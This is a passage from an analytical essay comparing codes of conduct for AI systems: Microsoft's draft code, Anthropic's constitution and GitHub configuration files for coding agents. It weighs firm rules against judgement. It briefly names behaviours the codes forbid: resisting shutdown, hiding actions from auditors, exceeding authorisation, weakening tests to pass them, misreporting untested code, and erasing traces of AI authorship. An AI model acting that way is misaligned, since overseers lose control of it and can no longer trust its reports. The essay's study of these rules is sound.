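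Much of the draft is more definite than a typical professional code, and few such codes rank duties so plainly. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, sets out a chain of command in which the code ranks first, the policies of the operator (the organisation that builds a product on the model) second and the user's preferences third. Text that a model finds on a web page or receives from another AI system has no authority by default. Models must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide what they have done from human auditors. When they work on their own, they have an agreed stopping condition and may not continue past it without fresh authorisation. A model should fail at a task rather than "meaningfully" violate the code to complete it, though the word "meaningfully" leaves room for argument.

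The chain of command ranks whose instructions count, so it gives no place to people whose interests are affected but who are neither operators nor users, such as someone applying for a loan from a bank that uses the model. The draft protects these outsiders mainly through its red lines, which operators and users cannot override. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), the red lines forbid help with weapons of mass destruction, malicious deepfakes and cyberattacks, and the ban on cyberattacks covers exploit code and intrusion procedures.

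A model bound by such a ban could not help the security experts in the ACM's booklet write their worm against the criminal web host, although the ACM approved of the worm in its analysis. The ban is easier to apply than the ACM's test of whether a harm is justified, because it excludes even harms that might be justified.

Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft was not using its draft code of conduct in training when it published it, and planned a revised version for the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. Hennis, who notes that Microsoft calls the draft a north star and not a guarantee of present performance, advises buyers to treat it as evidence of what Microsoft intends.

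### Anthropic's exemplary professional

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions but relies mostly on judgement. As one of the main aids to that judgement, Claude should consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from a human. The constitution lists standards that such a professional meets, including doing careful work even when nobody will check it, being honest about mistakes, staying within what one has been authorised to do, and refusing to harm or deceive third parties for a client. The stated aim is to keep standards from falling as AI takes over work from conscientious people.

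This relies on professional identity in place of a longer list of rules. It works where a profession has settled habits. An exemplary accountant does not backdate an invoice, and that norm probably appears many times in the human writing used to train a model. The method is weaker for data science, where even the most conscientious professionals disagree about how much inequality in a lending model's errors is acceptable.

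The constitution also lists differences that call for an adjustment. Claude often can't verify who it is talking to, or pause and consult a trusted colleague. Many people deliberately try to trick it. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Anthropic applies this reasoning to whistleblowing, which the ACM's code sometimes supports. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, and acknowledges that this can mean departing from what an exemplary professional would do. It gives three reasons: Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. These reasons are sensible, but the rule has a drawback. Under it, a model maintaining Horizon could have refused to write a misleading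 witness statement and objected to the people instructing it, but could not have decided on its own to warn a defendant.

### Instructions for coding agents

Most rules for AI systems come from sources other than company constitutions and professional societies. Software developers, for example, now keep configuration files in their projects that tell coding agents (AI systems that write and change software) how to behave. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two language models sorted the text by Australia's eight AI ethics principles. The researchers checked samples by hand, then read 702 samples closely.

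Statements related to ethics appeared in 39.4 per cent of the files and 61.5 per cent of the projects. The classification was reasonably accurate, but the figures depend on a broad definition of what relates to ethics. For example, an instruction to keep passwords out of error messages counts as privacy protection, although its author may have considered it only good engineering.

The instructions are concrete. Agents must stop and ask when a task is unclear, must not "delete or weaken tests just to make them pass", and must not describe untested code as working. Thousands of developers have turned some of the values in professional codes into rules for their own projects, even though bare lists of values may give developers little guidance, as Gogoll and colleagues argued. This was presumably easier for them than for the ACM, because each was writing for one piece of software and didn't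 need anyone else's vote.

Green would have expected these omissions. In the close reading, 57 per cent of the samples mentioned developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, and only 20 per cent mentioned end users or society. Wellbeing, the principle that covers society and the environment, appeared in 0.6 per cent of all files. Developers interpreted fairness as translation and access for disabled people, and none of the 93 fairness files dealt with discrimination. The rules are therefore definite, but they mostly cover an agent's duties to its colleagues.

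A definite instruction isn't necessarily a good one. Fifteen of the files covered whether to disclose an AI's contribution, and six of those included instructions to remove traces of it. Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the instructions. They recommend backing up written instructions with software controls, such as a setting that stops the agent from reading a password file. A professional society can't make a forbidden act impossible in this way.

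The table applies the four reading questions to one clause from each of the three documents. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code.

| | Microsoft's draft | Anthropic's constitution | One project's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clause** | No work past the agreed stopping condition without new authorisation | No harming or deceiving third parties on a client's behalf | No "more than 10 PRs per day per operator" |
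| **Does it rule out an option?** | Yes, carrying on to finish the job | Yes for deception, but "harm" needs interpreting | Yes, the eleventh proposal |
| **Does it rank duties?** | Authorisation comes before the task | Third parties come before the client | The limit comes before the agent's output |
| **To whom is the duty owed?** | The people in charge of the work | Third parties | The project's human reviewers |
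| **Is there a reason?** | People must keep control of AI | Standards should not fall as AI takes over work | Reviewers need to be able to keep up |

All three do better than the ACM's instruction to contribute to society. The rule on pull requests is the clearest and covers the smallest problem. Only Anthropic's clause protects people outside the work, and it also needs the most interpretation.

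### Whether a model needs firmer rules than a person

A model makes the same kind of decision far more often than any professional does. A widely used model might face one question a million times, so the extra time it takes to write a rule instead of a standard hardly matters. But if the rule fits many cases badly and wastes more time than it saves, those losses add up too.

Shared mistakes are another reason for firmness. Suppose 1,000 banks each employ an analyst, and each analyst has an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading a vague clause about testing. About 100 banks will release a bad model, and the others may notice and warn them. If all 1,000 banks instead rely on one AI model with the same chance of misreading the clause, there is a 90 per cent chance of no bad releases and a 10 per cent chance of 1,000. The average is 100 bad releases in both cases, but the second is more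 dangerous if the harm is hard to reverse, because if the AI misreads the clause, no bank will be doing the job properly for the others to compare themselves with.

People also argue with models in ways they rarely argue with professionals. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try hundreds of invented justifications in an afternoon. Any of them might work against a standard such as "unjustified harm", but a flat prohibition applies whatever the justification.

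There are good reasons not to write everything this way. Anthropic worries that training a model on rigid rules can teach it the wrong lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even to people who would not benefit, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A vague clause also does less damage in a model's code than in a profession's if the developer works out how it should apply. The ACM has almost no published precedents, but a company can put the same dilemma to a model thousands of times, see how it interprets the clause, and change the wording or the training. The public benefits much more if the company publishes the results, since otherwise the company settles the clause's meaning in private.

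So a model probably needs firmer content than a professional does on the limits of its authority, irreversible actions, and requests that people will try hard to disguise. On most other subjects it can work from general standards, provided someone keeps testing how it applies them.

Firm rules for models also face the old problem that when one engineer refuses to sign, another can sign instead. Copies of one model will usually all refuse the same request, which no profession can guarantee of its members. But Hennis points out that Microsoft's draft doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so if an MAI model refused a bank's request, the bank could send it to a different model, perhaps on the same platform. To prevent this, the companies would have to agree on the rule, as Davis wanted engineers to.

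There is no agreed rule yet on how unequal a lending model's errors may be. An AI model meant to follow the example of an exemplary data scientist therefore can't get a settled answer from the profession's codes. If the bank hasn't chosen a limit, the AI model has to pick one or ask the bank for one. If it picks one, every bank that uses it may end up applying the same limit, although no profession, legislature or applicant chose it.
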